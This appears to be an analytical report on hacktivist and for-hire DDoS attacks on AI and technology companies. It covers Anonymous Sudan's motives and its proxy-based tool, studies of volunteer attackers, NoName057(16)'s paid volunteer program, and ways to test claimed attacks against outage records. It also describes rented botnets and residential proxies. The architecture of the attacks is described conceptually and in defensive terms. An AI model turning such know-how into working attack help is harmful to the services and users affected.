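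The private messages also support his case. Ahmed offered "good money" for help against Israel's Home Front Command, which shows that he would spend money on a political target even where followers could not see. On 14 April 2023 he asked a helper to hit all of the Sudanese government's websites if the country's internet went down. That looks political too, but the helper replied by asking for "some crypto for today's attack", so people in the same operation did not necessarily share a motive.

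The main evidence that the attacks were advertising is how the group presented its successes. Prosecutors say that members added their contact details to the end of posts claiming attacks. Tom Scholl of Amazon Web Services told CyberScoop that the big attacks were a form of marketing, with rate cards. Even Estrada accepted that some attacks on large companies had worked as marketing. The business also existed from the beginning, or nearly so. The U.S. Department of Justice says the "Skynet/Godzilla-botnet" channel, which carried the names of the group's tools, was created on 9 January 2023, nine days before the first political post that prosecutors cite. Telegram channels can change their names, so this order is suggestive but not conclusive.

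Advertising also explains targets with little connection to Sudan, Islam or Gaza. In September 2023 the group attacked Steam, Hulu and Netflix within a week. It said it had attacked Netflix over LGBTQ content in its films, but prosecutors cite no reason for Steam or Hulu. After attacks on the social media sites Tumblr and Flickr, it announced that it would target any American company. That rule is too broad to explain why the group chose particular companies, and their fame is the most likely reason.

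A full list of targets would not settle what motivates the group, because customers used the same tool and Cloudflare found it hard to tell their attacks from the group's own. The size of the operation is also weak evidence. Some researchers doubted that genuine grassroots activists could afford so many rented servers, but investigators quoted by Stars and Stripes said the group defrauded hosting companies and moved between accounts quickly, often before a single billing cycle had ended. It could therefore have run a large operation without a rich sponsor or a profitable business.

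CrowdStrike prefers a third explanation, that the brothers mainly wanted notoriety and attention. This fits their anger when Microsoft blamed a technical fault and their determination to make OpenAI admit the attack. The explanation is hard to test separately from the other two, because fame would have helped the group both spread its message and sell its service.

The balance seems to have changed over time. Estrada's account better fits most of 2023, when the group attacked Israeli alert systems and organisations in countries it accused of insulting Islam. Krebs's description fits the period around March 2024 well. By then, the title of the group's main channel included the name of the attack service, InfraShutdown. Peterson describes posts that month in which the group claimed to be punishing Egypt for insults to Sudanese people on social media, interspersed with offers of attacks for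 $150 a day.

The attackers probably considered OpenAI a target for political reasons and gave it higher priority because ChatGPT was famous. If so, giving in to their demands by dismissing an employee or changing the chatbot would not have protected OpenAI, because it would still have been a famous American company.

### Why volunteers join, and why they stop

Anonymous Sudan had a few members and something to sell. Larger campaigns depend on volunteers, and researchers have much better data on what these volunteers did than on what they were thinking.

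Vu and colleagues collected about 358,000 reports of website defacements, in which an attacker replaces a page with a message, and 1.7 million records of DDoS attacks. The data ran from two months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to four months after. The defacement reports came from five online archives where attackers report their own work, and the DDoS records came from honeypots. The researchers also analysed 441 announcements by the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group formed at the Ukrainian government's request, and interviewed two defacers by text chat.

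Attacks rose quickly and soon fell back. One person carried out 178 of the 209 defacements of Russian sites on the day of the invasion. Defacements returned to their usual level after about two weeks. DDoS attacks began to rise about a week after the invasion, and the increase lasted around a month. Volunteers' reactions to the IT Army's posts also declined, even as its organisers listed more targets.

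Few of the defacers seemed to care much about the war. The researchers classified the messages left in 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites. About 46% were for amusement or reputation, such as a signature or a greeting to friends, and another 21% were personal mottos or moods. Fewer than 7% supported either country. Someone who defaces a Russian website in wartime and leaves only a nickname is probably not mainly protesting, though a bare signature doesn't prove that its author had no political views.

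The two interviewees belonged to teams that had attacked opposite sides. They had run out of targets and lost interest, and one said, "I join fast and leave fast". One also became afraid of arrest after the attacks received wide coverage, and stopped when others did. Both made money from hacking, and one claimed to have earned $5,000 in a month by selling databases and access to hacked sites. The researchers acknowledge that two people cannot represent a whole community. Both interviewees also had reasons to exaggerate their own importance.

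*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* therefore describes casual participants better than it describes a group like Anonymous Sudan. Its honeypots also missed application-layer attacks, which Anonymous Sudan preferred.

The follow-up study, *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, suggests that stronger political feeling does not make such campaigns last. It covered 105,432 defacements worldwide between August 2023 and January 2024, of which 1,816 hit Israeli or Palestinian sites. Nearly 31% of those carried a pro-Palestinian message, several times the share that took a side in the Ukraine data. Yet only about five defacers were still attacking Israeli sites after three weeks. The researchers did no interviews this time, so they inferred the loss of interest from the falling numbers.

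In interviews, committed hacktivists describe more principled motives. Romagna and Leukfeldt (2024), in *Becoming a hacktivist*, interviewed 28 people and compared their accounts with a psychological model of why people join protests, which has four elements: moral convictions, identification with a group, a sense of injustice and a belief that action will work. A violation of the person's moral values seemed to be the main trigger, and identification with a group was the next step. The interviewees may have made their past actions sound nobler than they were. The findings are compatible with the Cambridge data, because someone who joins a campaign out of outrage can still leave it a fortnight later out of boredom or fear.

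Some organisers have found ways to keep people involved. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that appeared in March 2022, gives volunteers a program that attacks targets its administrators choose. *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports on an investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak and security experts at RKS.Global, who downloaded and examined the program. A volunteer enters an access key and presses "Start", and the rest is largely automatic. Recruitment posts appeal to patriotism and promise easy money, and participants can rise through military-style ranks.

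NoName057(16) pays its volunteers very little. A volunteer whose device sends 500,000 successful requests in a day can earn 50 units of the group's internal currency, worth about $1.20, so ranks and patriotism probably matter more to most of them. Aalto University's *‘Gamified’ DDoS attacks wage psychological warfare against NATO states, finds study* mentions evidence from the dark web of rewards of up to $1,200 for successful attacks, so a few participants may earn much more. Hadi Ghanbari, the study's lead author, calls this mixture of activism and criminal incentives new. Anonymous Sudan had already combined politics with profit in 2023, although it charged customers for attacks, whereas NoName057(16) pays volunteers.

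NoName057(16) was still active four years after it first appeared, claiming 1,530 successful operations between late October 2025 and mid-March 2026. A volunteer who has lost interest can still be useful to the group if the program keeps running. By contrast, a campaign against an AI company that depended on outrage alone would probably fade within weeks, unless a small core had money, automation or a sponsor to keep it going.

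### Pro-Iranian claims in 2026 and objections to AI itself

In 2026 a pro-Iranian group, the Islamic Cyber Resistance in Iraq-313 Team, gave revenge as its reason for attacking technology companies. When Spotify failed for several hours on 12 May, the group claimed to have flooded its servers. According to TechRadar's *Pro-Iran hackers claim recent Spotify outage was revenge for US action* (2026), the group promised that revenge would reach "the killers of Imam Khamenei", Iran's former supreme leader. Spotify acknowledged problems with its app, but the claim of an attack came from the group. The group had also recently attacked Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, and Canonical confirmed a sustained attack on its web infrastructure.

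This reason explains the choice of targets even less well than Anonymous Sudan's did. Spotify is Swedish and Canonical is British, so neither fits a campaign against American companies, and the group doesn't accuse Spotify of anything in the quoted statement. Anonymous Sudan at least gave OpenAI a list of complaints and told it what to change. When a group attacks a company in revenge for a killing, the company has nothing to concede. The group may have chosen it only because it is well known and easy to disrupt, in which case a popular chatbot would also be a suitable target.

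Neither group's stated reasons included AI's effect on jobs, data centre construction or an AI company's military contracts. Anonymous Sudan did complain about AI in weapons and about ChatGPT's answers, but as part of its case against Israel. NullBulge, which claimed to oppose AI itself, broke into systems instead of flooding them with traffic. Other attacks on AI services may have been motivated by AI's own effects and gone unnoticed, because an attacker who posts no explanation leaves no public evidence of a motive.

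## Checking claimed attacks against outage records

On 5 March 2024, Facebook had an outage, and Anonymous Sudan posted a screenshot of it alongside claims about its own attacks. Peterson, the FBI agent following the channel, heard through a third party that the cause was internal to Facebook. Because the group was known for taking famous sites offline, the screenshot could suggest to its followers that it was responsible without an explicit claim.

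Anyone who takes credit for an outage claims that the service failed, that an attack caused the failure, and that a particular group launched the attack. Public records can usually show whether the service failed, but they rarely identify an attacker.

### What each record measures

The time of the post is the easiest thing to check. A group that names its target before users notice anything either caused the outage or guessed luckily. A claim posted an hour into an outage is weaker evidence, because the group may have learned of the outage from the news. The post should be compared with the time the service began to fail, which can be well before the company reports a problem. Claude Code's web sessions began to fail at 23:42 UTC on 13 August 2026, but Anthropic (2026) posted its first notice 54 minutes later. Any user who saw the errors in between could have claimed an attack and appeared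 to have known about it in advance.

Anonymous Sudan did slightly better than that in November 2023. It threatened to force OpenAI to admit it had been hit by a DDoS attack, which implies that OpenAI had not yet done so. The group therefore named the cause before OpenAI did, although a group that specialises in DDoS attacks was unlikely to name any other cause.

A company chooses what to publish on its status page. An entry there is good evidence that something failed, since companies gain little from inventing outages, but many entries give no cause. OpenAI's *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026) records a 24-minute "full outage" on 13 May without explaining it. Status pages can fail too. On 14 August, a certificate problem kept some users from reaching Claude's status page for about three hours, which would have looked suspicious if someone had been claiming an attack that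 morning.

The company's later report is usually better evidence, because its engineers have had time to study the logs. In its reports for July 2026, OpenAI attributed outages to a routing change on the 14th, cloud maintenance on the 19th and a provider's network maintenance on the 23rd. The last report mentions the provider's DDoS protections several times, so a careless reader could mistake that outage for an attack.

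Companies also have their own interests. Microsoft, for example, took 11 days to acknowledge the DDoS attacks of June 2023. Another company might prefer to blame attackers for its own mistake.

Check Host tests a site from its own machines, and the result applies only to the moment of the test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, on 16 July 2023 the group posted a link that showed PayPal offline, in a message that called the attack a "30-second test". The link alone did not show how long the outage lasted.

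A failed check may also mean only that the site blocked the checker. Sites under attack often block traffic from data centres, or all traffic from abroad, and Check Host's machines may fall into either group. Local customers could then use the site normally while every check failed. A check can also succeed during a real outage, because a content-delivery network can return a stored copy of the home page while the login system behind it is broken.

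The group also chooses which address to test and which result to post. If a healthy site fails one check in a hundred for ordinary reasons, someone who runs a hundred checks has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure to show followers.

Downdetector counts complaints from users. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States on 3 September and 2,800 from India. The difference may have more to do with where people use Downdetector than with where ChatGPT failed. Complaints don't show what caused an outage, and they tend to increase once it is in the news.

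Monitors that rely on user reports can also miss a real attack. Bluesky, a social network, confirmed attacks in April and August 2026 that each lasted about a day. Outage.Report's *Is Bluesky down?* (2026) logged 16 minutes of disruption in April and no incident in August. Its April entry began an hour and 44 minutes after Bluesky's staff received a report of the trouble. International Business Times' *Bluesky Down?* (2026) reported that monitoring services gave conflicting results during the August outage.

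NetBlocks measures connectivity, so it is most useful when a group claims to have cut off an internet provider or a country. It is less useful for checking claims about a chatbot, which can fail completely while every network between it and its users is working.

Network operators such as Cloudflare and Amazon can see the attack traffic itself, so they can establish that an attack took place, how large it was and what kind of machines sent it. But they usually see only the machines that relayed the traffic, not who directed it. Amazon employees told Peterson that attacks on the company's customers had come through open proxies, which were often all a victim could see. Operators can also make mistakes even with a good view of the traffic. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers mistook an internal fault for an attack.

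### How groups manufacture proof

The emails to NetBlocks about Sudatchad, the provider in Chad, were an attempt to get NetBlocks to name a culprit for an outage it had measured. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the email from the co-conspirator who posed as a journalist said that Anonymous Sudan had "apparently" caused the outage and linked to the group's Telegram account.

If NetBlocks had repeated this, the group could have cited a respected monitor as independent confirmation of its claim. The fake endorsement doesn't prove that the group invented the attack, because Sudatchad really was offline and the group may well have been responsible.

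Anonymous Sudan also used what other people had written. After claiming attacks on the universities of Cambridge and Manchester in February 2024, it quoted public comments about the disruption. In March it reposted messages in which the telecommunications company Zain tried to explain its outage to customers, and it linked to a news article about another attack it had claimed. A reader could easily count the article as a second source, but it would not be one if the reporter had relied on the group's Telegram posts.

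The group also exaggerated real attacks. On 9 October 2023 it announced that all of the Jerusalem Post's articles "have been deleted". Prosecutors describe only a flood of traffic against the newspaper, which can block access to articles but cannot delete them.

Ahmed Omer's private screenshots of attack logs are better evidence than a Check Host link, because they show the attack being launched and not just a site failing. But anyone can edit a screenshot, and the logs became convincing only when Peterson obtained the database and found his own test attacks in it. A group whose server has not been seized could still provide strong evidence by announcing in advance exactly when a service would fail and recover. This would also give the defender time to prepare, which may be why Anonymous Sudan preferred vague warnings such as "Coming soon, Google".

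### How often a false claim would match an outage

AI services have so many incidents that a group's claimed attack could coincide with one by luck. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) collects the entries on OpenAI's status page. Its monthly figures from 1 April to 17 November add up to 246 incidents in 5,543 hours, or slightly more than one a day. At least one incident was open 29% of that time, so a claim posted at a random moment would have had roughly that chance of coinciding with one.

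Most groups are less precise about time, which makes a match more likely. If incidents begin at random and at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one begins within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). For OpenAI, λ is 246 divided by 5,543, or about 0.044. A group that promised to attack "today" and then did nothing would have a 66% chance of seeing an incident begin that day. Incidents actually began on at least 11 of the first 17 days of November, or 65%.

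Many of these incidents would not support a claim to have taken ChatGPT down. One affected payments with some American business Mastercards and stayed open for almost four days. Others concerned advertising accounts or delays in customer support. Pingoru describes 15 incidents from November, and only four of them broadly affected chatting, logging in or the API. Together those four lasted 111 minutes. Counting only incidents of this kind makes a lucky match much less likely:

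| Period the claim covers | Chance that any OpenAI incident begins | Chance that a failure of chat, login or the API begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 24 hours | 66% | 21% |

The last column is rough, because it depends on four incidents in 17 days.

The incident rate also varies between services and months. Anthropic logged 15 incidents in the 15 days to 26 August, spread over ten days and including the failure of the status page. In the 15 days to 17 November, Anthropic (2026) logged nine. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), which covers only the chat site, shows incidents falling from 44 in July to nine in September. By the formula above, a false claim naming a single day would have had a 76% chance of matching an incident in July and a 26% chance in September. A fair test therefore needs the rate for the product and month named in the claim.

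Trackers also differ on how often incidents occur and how long they last. IsDown (2026) counts 228 ChatGPT incidents since October 2025, a little under four a week. At that rate, a claim naming a single day would have about a 42% chance of matching an incident by coincidence. IsDown reports that ChatGPT incidents typically end within 206 minutes, while Pingoru reports that incidents across all OpenAI products typically last eight hours.

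These rates determine how strongly a match supports a group's claim. If a real attack always produces an incident, then at OpenAI's overall rate, a match on a day named in advance is about 1.5 times as likely if the group is telling the truth as if it is lying. A match within an hour named in advance is 23 times as likely. Someone who initially gave the group a 20% chance of telling the truth should raise that to about 28% after a match on the named day, or 85% after a match within the named hour.

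This calculation works only for claims made before the outage. A group that waits for an outage and then takes credit will match the outage record whether or not it caused the outage, so the match is not evidence that it did. For most of the claims graded below, it is unclear whether the group made its claim before the service failed.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

The failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September are a useful control case because they show what the usual evidence looks like without a known attack. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, but calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, so the order of events is slightly uncertain. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's problems began at around 14:43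 and that the company had applied a fix by about 15:17. Claude recovered by 16:16, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", which could mean almost anything. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its failure happened in Memphis but did not say why. Only the routing error explains much, and OpenAI did not mention it in its status updates that day. None of the three companies reported an attack, though, and CircleID found no sign of a major failure at Cloudflare or in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services that could have affected them all.

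Suppose a group had announced at 15:00 UTC that it was attacking American AI companies. All three companies' status pages and tens of thousands of complaints on Downdetector would have supported the claim, and the failure of three rivals on one morning would have looked like a coordinated campaign. Check Host might well have shown some failures too. As further proof, the group could have linked to Walker's early report, which relied on Downdetector and was published at 15:36, about 19 minutes after OpenAI's first fix.

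User complaints can make a working service look like another victim. Users reported problems with Gemini at about the same time, and some news reports said four providers had failed, but CircleID found no Gemini incident in Google's service history for that day. Some of those users may have switched from ChatGPT and found Gemini slow, or assumed that every chatbot was down.

Outages at different AI services can overlap by chance. In September, OpenAI had an incident open 18% of the time and Claude.ai about 1.5%. If their incidents were independent, both would have had one open at the same time for about two hours that month. An overlap that also includes Grok should be rarer. However, the Memphis outage also affected some of SpaceXAI's computing customers, so some of the failures may have shared a cause.

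### Grading the claims

The table below grades claims by what someone other than the claimant has established. "Attack and attacker" means the victim confirmed an attack and other evidence identifies who launched it. "Attack only" means the victim confirmed an attack but no independent evidence ties it to the group. "Outage only" means the service failed but the victim has not publicly confirmed an attack. "No outage" would mean the service was working normally.

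| Date | Target | Claimant | What others have established | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 November 2023 | ChatGPT | Anonymous Sudan | OpenAI reported traffic that looked like a DDoS attack; prosecutors trace it to the group's server | Attack and attacker |
| December 2023 | ChatGPT | Anonymous Sudan | An outage of about 40 minutes; the indictment lists no attack | Outage only |
| 5 March 2024 | Facebook | Anonymous Sudan, by implication | An outage that the FBI agent was told was internal | Outage only |
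| 10 March 2025 | X | Dark Storm | X's owner, Elon Musk, reported an attack | Attack only |
| 1 April 2026 | Chime | A pro-Iranian group | Chime confirmed a disruption; an insider described a DDoS attack | Outage only |
| 7 April 2026 | Pinterest | The same group | Pinterest confirmed a DDoS attack | Attack only |
| 15–16 April 2026 | Bluesky | 313 Team | Bluesky confirmed a DDoS attack | Attack only |
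| 12 May 2026 | Spotify | 313 Team | Spotify acknowledged problems with its app | Outage only |
| 22 May 2026 | OpenAI | "Cyber Av3ngers" | Too little to assess | Not graded |
| 16–17 August 2026 | Bluesky | 313 Team | Bluesky confirmed a DDoS attack | Attack only |

No case in the table is graded "no outage", probably because journalists seldom write about a claim when nothing has visibly failed. Groups post thousands of claims a year, and many of the obscure ones might deserve that grade. The alleged attack on xAI in January 2024 doesn't fit the scale, because prosecutors cite neither a public claim nor an outage.

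The same group made both 2023 claims of attacks on ChatGPT, but the evidence for them is very different. The U.S. Department of Justice lists attacks that December on Dubai's airport, Europol, six European Union websites, the Red Cross and targets in Chad, but not on ChatGPT. Prosecutors had evidence about the group's activities that month, and ChatGPT would have been an obvious example to include. Its absence makes the December claim doubtful but doesn't disprove it, because the indictment describes only a small selection of the attacks in the group's database.

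X's repeated outages in March 2025 show why a victim's confirmation doesn't identify the attacker. Dark Storm, a pro-Palestinian group, claimed responsibility for them on Telegram, and Elon Musk blamed a "massive cyberattack". Musk later said the traffic had come from internet addresses in the Ukraine area, but that is weak evidence about who was responsible, since attackers routinely send traffic through other people's machines.

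The pro-Iranian claims of 2026 are easier to assess because several victims gave details. Pinterest told Bloomberg that it had stopped the attack within minutes and that less than 2% of its traffic was affected (*Pro-Iran group takes credit for cyberattacks on Chime, Pinterest*). A user or an automated checker in that 2% could still have found the site completely offline. Chime disclosed its outage without giving a reason, and Bloomberg's only source for the DDoS explanation was a person who asked not to be named. Other companies may also withhold the cause of an outage, so some claims graded "outage only" are probably true. Bloomberg could not substantiate the group's other recent claims against American companies.

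Bluesky's staff learned of intermittent outages at about 11:40 p.m. Pacific time on 15 April and worked through the night to counter what the company called a "sophisticated" attack. Paganini (2026), in *Bluesky hit by 24-hour DDoS attack as pro-Iran group claims responsibility*, reports that the attack disrupted feeds, notifications, threads and search. The attack lasted about a day, but the outages were intermittent, so a group that claims to have taken a site down for 24 hours may be counting the whole time it spent attacking. Bluesky found no evidence of access to private user data.

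Bluesky failed again on Sunday 16 August. The next day it confirmed another DDoS attack and said it had improved its defences. Сизов (2026), in *Bluesky стверджує, що нещодавній збій у роботі компанії був спричинений DDoS-атакою*, describes a public forum thread in which security researchers reported that Iranian-backed attackers had claimed responsibility. The thread named the 313 Team and also mentioned a claimed attack on the code-sharing site GitHub. It is unclear whether the same people carried out both attacks on Bluesky, and Begeek's *Bluesky devient une cible récurrente des attaques DDoS* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the claimants' involvement in the second.

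The 313 Team has claimed at least three attacks that the victims confirmed, two on Bluesky and one on Canonical. This makes its Spotify claim more believable than a similar claim from an unknown group. But its record is only moderate evidence, because a group can take credit for another group's attack as easily as for an accident, and Paganini warns that the 313 Team often exaggerates its impact. Spotify's outage could have been an attack, but an ordinary fault would explain the public facts equally well.

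No hacktivist claim from 2025 or 2026 against Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity seems to be well documented. The claim against OpenAI on 22 May 2026 is known mainly from an aggregator site's short summary of Technosports' *OpenAI Cyberattack*, and the article itself no longer loads there. The summary attributes the disruption to Cyber Av3ngers, a group tied to Iran, but doesn't include a time of day or a statement from OpenAI.

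A matching entry on OpenAI's status page would be weak evidence for the group's claim. The company had 30 incidents that May, so any given day had about a 62% chance of containing the start of one. The group could also have named a different company and found a match, since IsDown (2026) lists two Claude incidents on 22 May, at 04:16 and 10:17 UTC.

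## How attack capacity is rented: proxies, cloud servers and botnets

Victims can often confirm an attack without identifying the attacker, largely because attackers rarely own the machines that send the traffic. Anonymous Sudan rented cloud servers and passed its requests through strangers' machines. Other attackers buy time on a botnet or persuade volunteers to lend their computers.

### Inside Anonymous Sudan's tool

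The group sold its attack tool under the names Godzilla, Skynet and InfraShutdown, and usually called it a botnet. Cloudflare calls it a "Distributed Cloud Attack Tool" and describes three layers. The operator or a paying customer logs in to the command-and-control server and chooses a target. That server passes the order to rented cloud servers, which generate the requests and send them through open proxies to the target.

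Amazon says the open proxies its analysts described to Peterson were typically misconfigured web servers. They were not hijacked devices, so the tool was not a true botnet. Anonymous Sudan only had to find machines that were already open to anyone, without writing malware or breaking into thousands of devices.

Each proxy opens its own connection to the target, so the target's logs record the proxy's address but not that of the cloud server behind it. To find that server, an investigator needs records from the proxy or from a network that carried the traffic to the proxy. Amazon began tracking the group in June 2023 with a threat-intelligence system called MadPot, and eventually identified the hosting companies whose servers were sending the traffic. Engadget's *Two Sudanese brothers accused of launching a dangerous series of DDoS attacks* reports that many of the servers were in the United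 States, which would have made it easier for the FBI to search them.

A rented server can have far more bandwidth than a hijacked device. Rapper Bot, a botnet described below, commonly produced two to three terabits per second from 65,000 to 95,000 hijacked devices, or about 30 megabits per second each. One rented server with a ten-gigabit connection could match more than 300 of them. According to Radware's *InfraShutdown*, Anonymous Sudan's network-layer floods reached 600 gigabits per second, which would take about 60 such servers or 20,000 hijacked devices. The group may have needed fewer servers, because Cloudflare says it sometimes used amplification, in which an attacker sends small queries to other people's servers with the victim's address as the forged return address, so that the much larger replies go to the victim.

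However, rented servers have few addresses, and a defender could block 60 of them almost immediately. The proxies spread the requests over tens of thousands of addresses, so the group combined a data centre's bandwidth with as wide a range of addresses as a botnet has.

SC Media reports that the security company CyberCX had "high confidence" that much of the group's proxy infrastructure consisted of paid services, which it estimated would cost at least $2,700 a month. Cloudflare found that the group used free proxies and, in some cases, paid ones. The two companies probably saw different attacks. Two customers paying $1,700 a month would have covered CyberCX's minimum estimate.

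Commercial proxy companies sell the same service for ordinary purposes, such as comparing prices in different countries, but attackers can buy it too. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that attackers used two of these companies, the American RayoByte and the Russian-founded FineProxy, to flood the Philippine news site Rappler in October 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the member of Anonymous Sudan who tried to buy Israeli proxies that month told the seller that the "project" needed unlimited bandwidth for "a few hours to days".

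The group's advertisements probably exaggerated the tool's power. In February 2024 the group advertised a version with up to 2.4 terabytes per second, which is 19.2 terabits per second and 32 times the peak that Radware reported. The seller may have confused bytes with bits, but 2.4 terabits would still be four times that peak. Radware's figure seems to describe early 2023, so the tool may have become more powerful by then.

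### Rapper Bot and its customers

Operators of conventional botnets often sell access to them. Many of these botnets use code from Mirai, malware whose source code appeared on a hacking forum in 2016.

Rapper Bot is one of the best-documented botnets for hire. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, the botnet had been active since at least 2021, and its largest attack may have exceeded six terabits per second. Between April and early August 2025, customers launched more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims in over 80 countries, or roughly 3,000 attacks a day and 20 per victim. These figures come from companies that monitored the botnet. Foltz deleted his logs about once a week, so investigators couldn't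 count the earlier attacks.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) summarises the criminal complaint, which Peterson wrote after moving from the FBI to a Defense Department investigative service. The most frequent and lucrative customers were extortionists who threatened online businesses, including gambling companies in China. Foltz said he split the profits equally with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings". They limited most customers to 60-second attacks, partly to avoid attention, but let some high-paying customers run longer, larger ones. While agents searched Foltz's home, Peterson sat beside him and watched messages arrive promising payments of $800 and then $1,000.

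Prosecutors charged Foltz with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reports that he signed an agreement to plead guilty, which prosecutors filed on 21 August 2026. He faces up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Several sources link Rapper Bot to the outages at X on 10 March 2025, which Dark Storm claimed to have caused. The Justice Department did not name the victims, CBS News noted, and the prosecutors' announcement mentions only "a popular social media platform". XLab, the research laboratory of the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, said it had observed Rapper Bot attacks that coincided with X's downtime, according to Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*. Better evidence comes from Foltz, who told authorities he had suspended customers who used the botnet to attack X, according to Complex's *Oregon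 Man, 22, Accused of Massive 'Rapper Bot' Cyber Attacks*, which cites Oregon Live.

Foltz had little reason to invent a famous victim, so Rapper Bot probably sent at least some of the traffic. The customer is still unknown. Dark Storm may have rented the botnet, or it may have claimed an attack that somebody else paid for.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

XLab had linked Rapper Bot to attacks on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek less than six weeks earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, and its app passed ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) gives XLab's account of the attacks that followed.

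XLab dates the first attacks to 3 or 4 January. The attackers began with amplification, which is fairly easy to filter because it produces kinds of replies that a chatbot never needs to receive. On 28 January they added many application-layer requests sent through proxies. Early on 30 January, two botnets, Rapper Bot and HailBot, joined in two waves an hour apart. XLab traced their orders to 16 command-and-control servers and counted more than 100 times as many attack commands as on 28 January.

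A second security company, NSFOCUS, detected three waves of attacks against one of DeepSeek's addresses between 25 and 27 January, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*. When DeepSeek moved to a new address, the attackers quickly followed. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* takes this as a sign of a professional team. The quick move is weak evidence, because a website has to publish its current address for browsers to find it, and a simple program can check it every minute.

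XLab concluded that the attackers had hired the botnets, because it had seen customers use each one against more than 100 targets a day in many countries, a pattern that fits a business rather than a group with a cause. The American case against Foltz later supported the view that Rapper Bot was for hire. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) adds little about the attack itself, because it examines samples of the two botnets' malware from Antiy's own library and relies on XLab for the link to DeepSeek.

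DeepSeek reported "large-scale malicious attacks" without describing them, and temporarily restricted new registrations to people with Chinese mobile numbers. Some of the disruption may have come from the rush of new users. None of these accounts identifies who paid for the attacks or why, so they are not evidence of hacktivism. The use of Rapper Bot against both DeepSeek and X suggests that the attackers used the same supplier, but doesn't show that they were the same people.

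### Record attacks and residential proxies

Other botnets soon produced much larger floods than Rapper Bot. In mid-May 2025, Cloudflare blocked an attack of 7.3 terabits per second, then the largest on record. In the third quarter it blocked one of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet for hire that had infected an estimated one to four million devices. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this attack lasted 69 seconds. The record attack, at 31.4 terabits per second, came in the fourth quarter, and PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and a botnet called KimWolf.

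Cloudflare announced no larger attack in its two threat reports for the first nine months of 2026. Attacks above one terabit per second rose from 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) says that some record-breaking attacks have lasted only 35 seconds, although the disruption they cause can take hours to clear. It also recorded an attack from Mirai-type devices in August 2026 that lasted 49.7 hours.

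These record floods threaten a chatbot less than their size suggests, because the largest equalled about 6% of Cloudflare's total capacity and most of the traffic in such floods is easy to recognise as junk. Smaller companies along the traffic's route may suffer more. KrebsOnSecurity reported in October 2025 that the largest botnet was drawing most of its power from devices on American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, which made it harder to limit collateral damage.

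The same household devices can also earn money as residential proxies, which forward a customer's traffic through home internet connections. Requests then appear to come from ordinary households, which is useful for an application-layer attack. KimWolf seems to have combined the two businesses. Peterson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, accuses Jacob Butler, a Canadian, of helping to run KimWolf and selling access to it. Security researchers also told Peterson that Butler operated a criminal residential proxy service called Resi.to.

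In messages that Peterson attributes to Butler, a user of the Resi.to account wrote that more than 700,000 of the addresses in its pool, or 28%, were in the United States, which would put the total at about 2.5 million. The user joked that a defender "can't ban USA". An American AI company would have to turn away a large share of its customers to block every home network with an infected device.

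The two businesses also interfered with each other. In January 2026 the same user considered dropping the DDoS functions because the proxies worked badly whenever someone launched an attack. A household device has little bandwidth, and a flood uses all of it. An operator who can earn steady money from proxies may have a reason to stop selling floods, but other attackers could still use the proxies to hide.

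### Volunteers' computers

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) has supporters run its program, DDoSia, on their own computers, so it doesn't have to infect anyone's devices or rent servers to generate traffic.

Each volunteer supplies little traffic. A volunteer earns about $1.20 for 500,000 requests a day, which is fewer than six per second. The group would need about 1,700 such volunteers to sustain 10,000 requests per second, the rate at which Anonymous Sudan claimed it could bring down a site behind Cloudflare. An hour of that traffic would cost the group about $86 at the same rate of pay, while Anonymous Sudan charged $100 for a whole day.

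Volunteers also attack from home computers with residential IP addresses, and no hosting company can shut them all off at once. Having many participants lets a group present its attacks as a popular movement, which it cannot do with rented servers.

### What an attack costs each side

Anonymous Sudan's lowest price for a day's full access was $100. Suppose a customer pays this and takes a chatbot completely offline for one hour. If the chatbot earns $100 million a year, spread evenly across the year, the company loses up to $11,400 in revenue, or 114 times what the attacker paid. If only one in ten such purchases caused an outage like this, the expected loss would still be about 11 times the price. For a service that earns $1 billion a year, both ratios are ten times higher.

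The actual loss of revenue would usually be smaller. Monthly subscribers have already paid, and some customers who pay per request will send their requests later. But the calculation leaves out engineers' time, refunds and customers who leave for a competitor. The buyer's risk is also small. Amazon says groups like Anonymous Sudan sometimes offer refunds when an attack fails.

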